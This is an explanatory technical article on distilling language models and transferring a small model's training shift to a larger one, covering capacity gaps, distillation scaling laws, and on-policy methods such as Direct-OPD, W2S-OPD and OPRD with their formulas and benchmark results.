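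To find a rule for choosing the teacher, Zhang's team cut down GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters to make students, then trained each student to imitate the model it came from. The best teacher was consistently about 2.5 times the student's size. The rule also seemed to hold for a 3B student, which scored 22.5 on the reading test DROP after learning from Llama 2 7B and 18.9 after learning from the stronger 13B version. However, making a 3B student from a 13B model means removing 77% of it, compared with 57% for a 7B model, so the heavier cutting may explain part of the lower score.

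The largest controlled study is by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. Their models had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, and they fitted a formula to 697 distillation runs. It predicts the student's loss, which measures how badly a model predicts new text, so lower is better:

$$L_S = L_T+\frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\Big(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde L_S}\Big)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

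In words, the student's loss $L_S$ is the teacher's loss $L_T$ plus a penalty for imperfect imitation.

- The last bracket shrinks as the student's size $N_S$ and the number of training tokens $D_S$ grow, so a larger or longer-trained student imitates better.
- The two factors before it grow as the teacher's loss falls, because a better teacher is harder to imitate.
- $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of text.
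- The other letters are fitted constants, such as $c_0=2.549$ and $d_1=1.315$.

A better teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the penalty. Putting the published constants into the formula gives these predictions for a 198M student trained on 128 billion tokens, with teachers that each saw 20 tokens per parameter:

| Teacher | Teacher's loss | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 546M | 2.51 | 2.54 |
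| 2.72B | 2.18 | 2.45 |
| 7.75B | 2.00 | 2.47 |

Ordinary training without a teacher would give 2.48. In this example, the weak teacher does more harm than the one that is too strong. The difference between the two larger teachers is within the formula's error of about 1%, but Busbridge and colleagues also saw students get worse with stronger teachers in their actual runs.

Researchers studying distillation found that a teacher's size matters only through its loss. A small teacher trained for a long time can therefore be as hard to imitate as a larger one, so a rule based on size alone works only if all the teachers have had comparable training for their size.

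A more recent test used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token in it. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6B Qwen3 student to imitate an 8B teacher on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The teacher solved 64.5% of the puzzles. The student started at 5% and averaged 20.2% over training, about the same as with reinforcement learning and no teacher (20.6%). This result is consistent with a capacity gap, but the team didn't try a teacher closer to the student's size.

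### When the teacher is the smaller model

Busbridge and colleagues also distilled small teachers into larger students. Given enough computation, the students could outperform teachers of up to 2.72B parameters, but with still more text their loss rose again until it matched the teacher's. A larger student can represent everything the smaller teacher does, so with enough examples it learns to copy the teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi's linear student similarly lost its advantage as the number of weak labels grew.

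The scaling law's penalty is always positive, so it never predicts that a student will outperform its teacher. It therefore can't help estimate how much a strong model could gain from a weak one.

Imitating a weaker teacher can harm a student model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) used on-policy distillation to train R1-Distill-7B, a reasoning model, to imitate JustRL-1.5B, which scored 51.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. R1-Distill-7B's score fell from 56.7% to roughly 50%.

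Park and colleagues got a large gain from the same kind of training, but their small teacher was better at the task than the student. The student, Qwen3-8B, started at an average of 26.0% on four mathematics tests, while the 4B teacher scored 38.7% after reinforcement learning. Size is therefore a poor guide to which model is weaker. The student improved quickly and then stalled near the teacher's level.

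### What this means for preference pairs

All of these results concern imitation, and the capacity gap may not carry over to preference pairs. The gap appears when a student has to match probabilities that it can't reproduce, whereas DPO only requires the chosen answer to become more likely relative to the rejected one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gap may matter less even in ordinary training on a teacher's written answers, because text contains much less information about the teacher than its full probabilities do. So their factor of 2.5 is no guide to choosing the generators for preference data.

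A capacity gap also would not explain why the strongest chosen answers in Geng and colleagues' experiments hurt the student only when the rejected answers were also strong. The harm from imitating a weaker model applies to any SFT on that model's chosen answers before DPO, but not to DPO itself.

### Transferring the change in a small model

Training usually improves a small model even if it remains worse than the student. The improvement shows in the log-ratio of its probabilities after and before training:

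$$\Delta(y)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)}$$

This is the same quantity as $g(y)$ in the DPO loss, but measured on the small model.

Feng, Gao and colleagues explain why it can stand in for a reward. If reinforcement learning maximizes a reward $r$ with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result is $\pi_{\text{after}}\propto\pi_{\text{before}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Taking logarithms gives

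$$\Delta(y)=\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. So the two versions of the small model together contain its reward, up to a scale and a constant for each prompt. Real training only approximates this ideal.

The strong model can then use that reward while starting from its own probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{strong}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

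Here $\alpha$ sets how closely the strong model stays to where it started. Suppose a problem has one right and one wrong answer. Training moved the small model's probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.75 for the right answer and 0.25 for the wrong one, so the ratios are 1.5 and 0.5. The strong model starts with 0.6 and 0.4. With $\alpha=1$, multiplying these by the ratios gives 0.9 and 0.2. Dividing by their sum of 1.1 gives about 0.82 and 0.18, so the strong model is now more likely to be right than either model was before the transfer.

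The advantage of reweighting over imitation is clearer if the strong model initially assigns the right answer a probability of 0.9. Reweighting raises that to about 0.96, while perfect imitation of the small model would lower it to 0.75.

Pan and colleagues' formula for the result of DPO training has the same form, with the chosen generator in place of $\pi_{\text{after}}$ and the rejected one in place of $\pi_{\text{before}}$. In theory, DPO on pairs that rank a small model's later answers above its earlier ones therefore leads to the same result, but the pairs contain only a sample of what the two versions would write. A developer can use the log-ratio to score any text, including the strong model's own answers. Computing it requires access to the small models' probabilities, whereas training on an existing dataset of pairs does not.

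### From steering to training

The reweighting doesn't require training the strong model. Park and colleagues describe methods from 2024 that use a small model's shift to steer a larger, frozen model as it generates text. However, the small models have to keep running alongside the large one.

In the same year, Zhu and colleagues' weak-to-strong preference optimization instead used the shift as a training target, with existing text. Three methods from 2026 apply the shift to answers the student writes during training.

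#### Direct-OPD

Direct-OPD, a method from Feng, Gao and colleagues, uses the log-ratio as a reward for each token. At every point in an answer, the student's most likely next tokens get a positive reward if reinforcement learning made them more likely in the small model, and a negative one otherwise. A penalty keeps the student near its starting point. No program or person has to check the student's answers.

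The small model was R1-Distill-1.5B, which became JustRL-1.5B through reinforcement learning. These are the scores in percent:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, before and after its own training | 28.5 → 51.3 | 24.0 → 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |

Qwen3-4B and R1-Distill-7B both started above the trained small model, so their gains are weak-to-strong. Qwen3-4B gained the fewest points, but it had the least room to improve. The gains were 19%, 19% and 15% (in table order) of the AIME 2024 answers each student had been getting wrong, so the shift was not clearly less useful to the better students.

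Using a stronger small model didn't produce much larger gains. Feng, Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 1.5B model that had improved from 61.8% to 72.5% on AIME 2024. Qwen3-1.7B gained 10.7 points from that model's shift, compared with 10.0 from JustRL's, and R1-Distill-7B gained 4.9, compared with 6.4.

The main attraction of transfer is that it saves compute. In one set-up, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 hours on 32 A100 processors for the 1.5B model and 320 hours for the 7B model. The transfer added about four hours on eight processors.

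#### W2S-OPD

In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) build an artificial teacher from three models. For each token, they add a multiple of the difference between two small models' scores to the strong model's raw score (its logit), then convert the result into probabilities. This applies the same reweighting one token at a time. The student then imitates this teacher on answers the student itself generates.

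The two small models don't have to be the same model before and after training. Yu and colleagues tried three kinds of contrast with Qwen3-8B as the student. The averages cover four mathematics and three programming tests:

| Contrast between small models | Their mathematics averages | Student's mathematics | Student's programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (student before training) | – | 17.0 | 57.6 |
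| 4B after and before reinforcement learning | 48.8 and 14.9 | 51.8 | 60.9 |
| 4B and 0.6B | 14.9 and 1.7 | 23.0 | 58.8 |
| 4B with correct and with wrong hints | 14.9 without hints | 18.4 | 58.7 |

The largest gain came from a small model that was far better at mathematics than the student. Plain imitation of that model brought the student to 46.5, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the new method. The new method added the last 5.3 points, which took the student past its teacher. In programming, the student finished just below its teacher's 61.5.

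The contrast between the 4B and 0.6B models is closer to the weak preference pairs of Geng and colleagues. Both models were weaker than the student and neither had extra training, yet their difference raised the student's mathematics average by 6.0 points. Nearly half of that gain came from one of the four tests. The student also ran with long reasoning turned off, so some of the gain may have come from restoring behavior it had already learned. The contrast between hints needs a correct solution for every problem, and it helped least in mathematics.

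The student did worse than with plain imitation when the added difference was too weak, and its scores fell on most benchmarks when the difference was too strong.

#### OPRD

On-policy reverse distillation (OPRD), from Park and colleagues, keeps ordinary reinforcement learning with checked answers and uses the small model only to speed it up. Let $g$ be the update that reinforcement learning calls for at one token, and $d$ the direction of the small model's shift, scaled to length 1. OPRD replaces $g$ with

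$$\tilde g=g+\lambda\,(d\cdot g)\,d$$

The default is $\lambda=0.5$, which makes the part of the update along $d$ 1.5 times as large. If $g=(2,1)$ and $d=(1,0)$, the new update is $(3,1)$. If $g=(-2,1)$, it is $(-3,1)$, so the student moves away from the small model's shift faster. Early in training, OPRD uses a smaller $\lambda$ for updates that move away from the shift. The checked answers always determine whether the student moves toward or away from the shift, so the small model can't cap the student's performance.

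Park and colleagues compared the methods with 4B teachers and 8B students. "Strings" is a text-manipulation task. Scores for trained students are averages over five points during training, so they also reward fast learning:

| Training | AIME 2024 | Liar puzzles | Strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before | 25.6 | 11.0 | 3.0 |
| 4B teacher | 42.5 | 57.5 | 32.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 46.6 | 54.2 | 35.5 |
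| Plain imitation | 46.9 | 55.0 | 35.1 |
| Direct-OPD | 35.0 | 49.2 | 29.2 |
| W2S-OPD | 53.0 | 59.5 | 35.2 |
| OPRD | 66.9 | 73.3 | 42.2 |

OPRD also scored highest on programming with an 8B teacher and a 14B student, averaging 40.1, compared with 38.5 for plain imitation and 35.8 for reinforcement learning alone. It added about 12% to training time.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Direct-OPD and W2S-OPD because, unlike OPRD, they had no checked answers during training. Park and colleagues also took the two methods' settings from the original papers, although Feng, Gao and colleagues had found that the best settings differ between teachers and students. Still, Direct-OPD finished below the teacher on all three tasks, so its success on other models doesn't guarantee a gain.

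### Where the transferred change misleads

The shift in a small model's probabilities during training is informative only for text that the model can predict reasonably well. If it gives a token a probability of 0.0001 before training and 0.001 afterwards, the ratio is 10, even though both probabilities are close to zero. Feng, Gao and colleagues suspect that this happens late in long answers. Training Qwen3-1.7B on answers of up to 6,000 tokens moved it further in the small model's direction than training on answers of up to 2,000, but its average score on the two AIME tests was lower, at 45.6% compared with 48.8%.

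The shift also includes habits unrelated to correctness, much like the stylistic differences between a fixed pair of generators. On a puzzle called Color Cube, reinforcement learning had made Park and colleagues' 4B teacher write much shorter answers. The 8B student quickly shortened its own answers, then got stuck at 52.5%, below reinforcement learning alone. When the team instead measured the shift from a later checkpoint, after the teacher's answers had already become short, the student reached 89.5%. This fix relied on checkpoints saved during the teacher's training, which someone with only two released models would not have.

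Another weakness of OPRD is that it can only amplify an existing update. Most of a 1.7B student's answers to the liar puzzles were invalid, so they earned the same reward and provided no signal for reinforcement learning. OPRD stayed below 20%, while imitation of an 8B teacher reached 40.5%.

Follow-up work tries to apply the shift more selectively. *WDL-OPD* (2026) describes OPD², a method that keeps only the updates on which the shift and ordinary imitation agree. *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (2026) tries to identify the tokens Direct-OPD should act on.

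The papers on Direct-OPD, W2S-OPD and OPRD test these methods mostly on problems with checkable answers. None tests them on preferences between chat answers, as Zhu and colleagues did with their earlier method. The closest result is for instruction following, where training on mathematics raised the IFBench score of Yu and colleagues' student from 26.3% to 27.0%, while plain imitation lowered it to 25.9%.

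Another 2026 method, Liang, Wang and colleagues' *Allspark*, passes on a small model's training as text, so it is easier to use across model families that split text into different tokens. The small model learns to take turns with a frozen copy of itself while reasoning about a problem. A stronger model then replaces the copy without further training. With a 1.7B helper, Qwen3-4B went from 81.2% to 82.8% on logical reasoning and from 96.9% to 96.1% on mathematics, differences of one or two questions out of 128. A helper trained by ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the mathematics score to 89.8%. Results were better at a much larger scale, where the smaller model had 276 billion parameters. On 96 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, it raised the best score of a 975-billion-parameter model in the same family from 78.1% to 81.6%, and it improved Kimi K2.6, from another developer, by 11.5 points.
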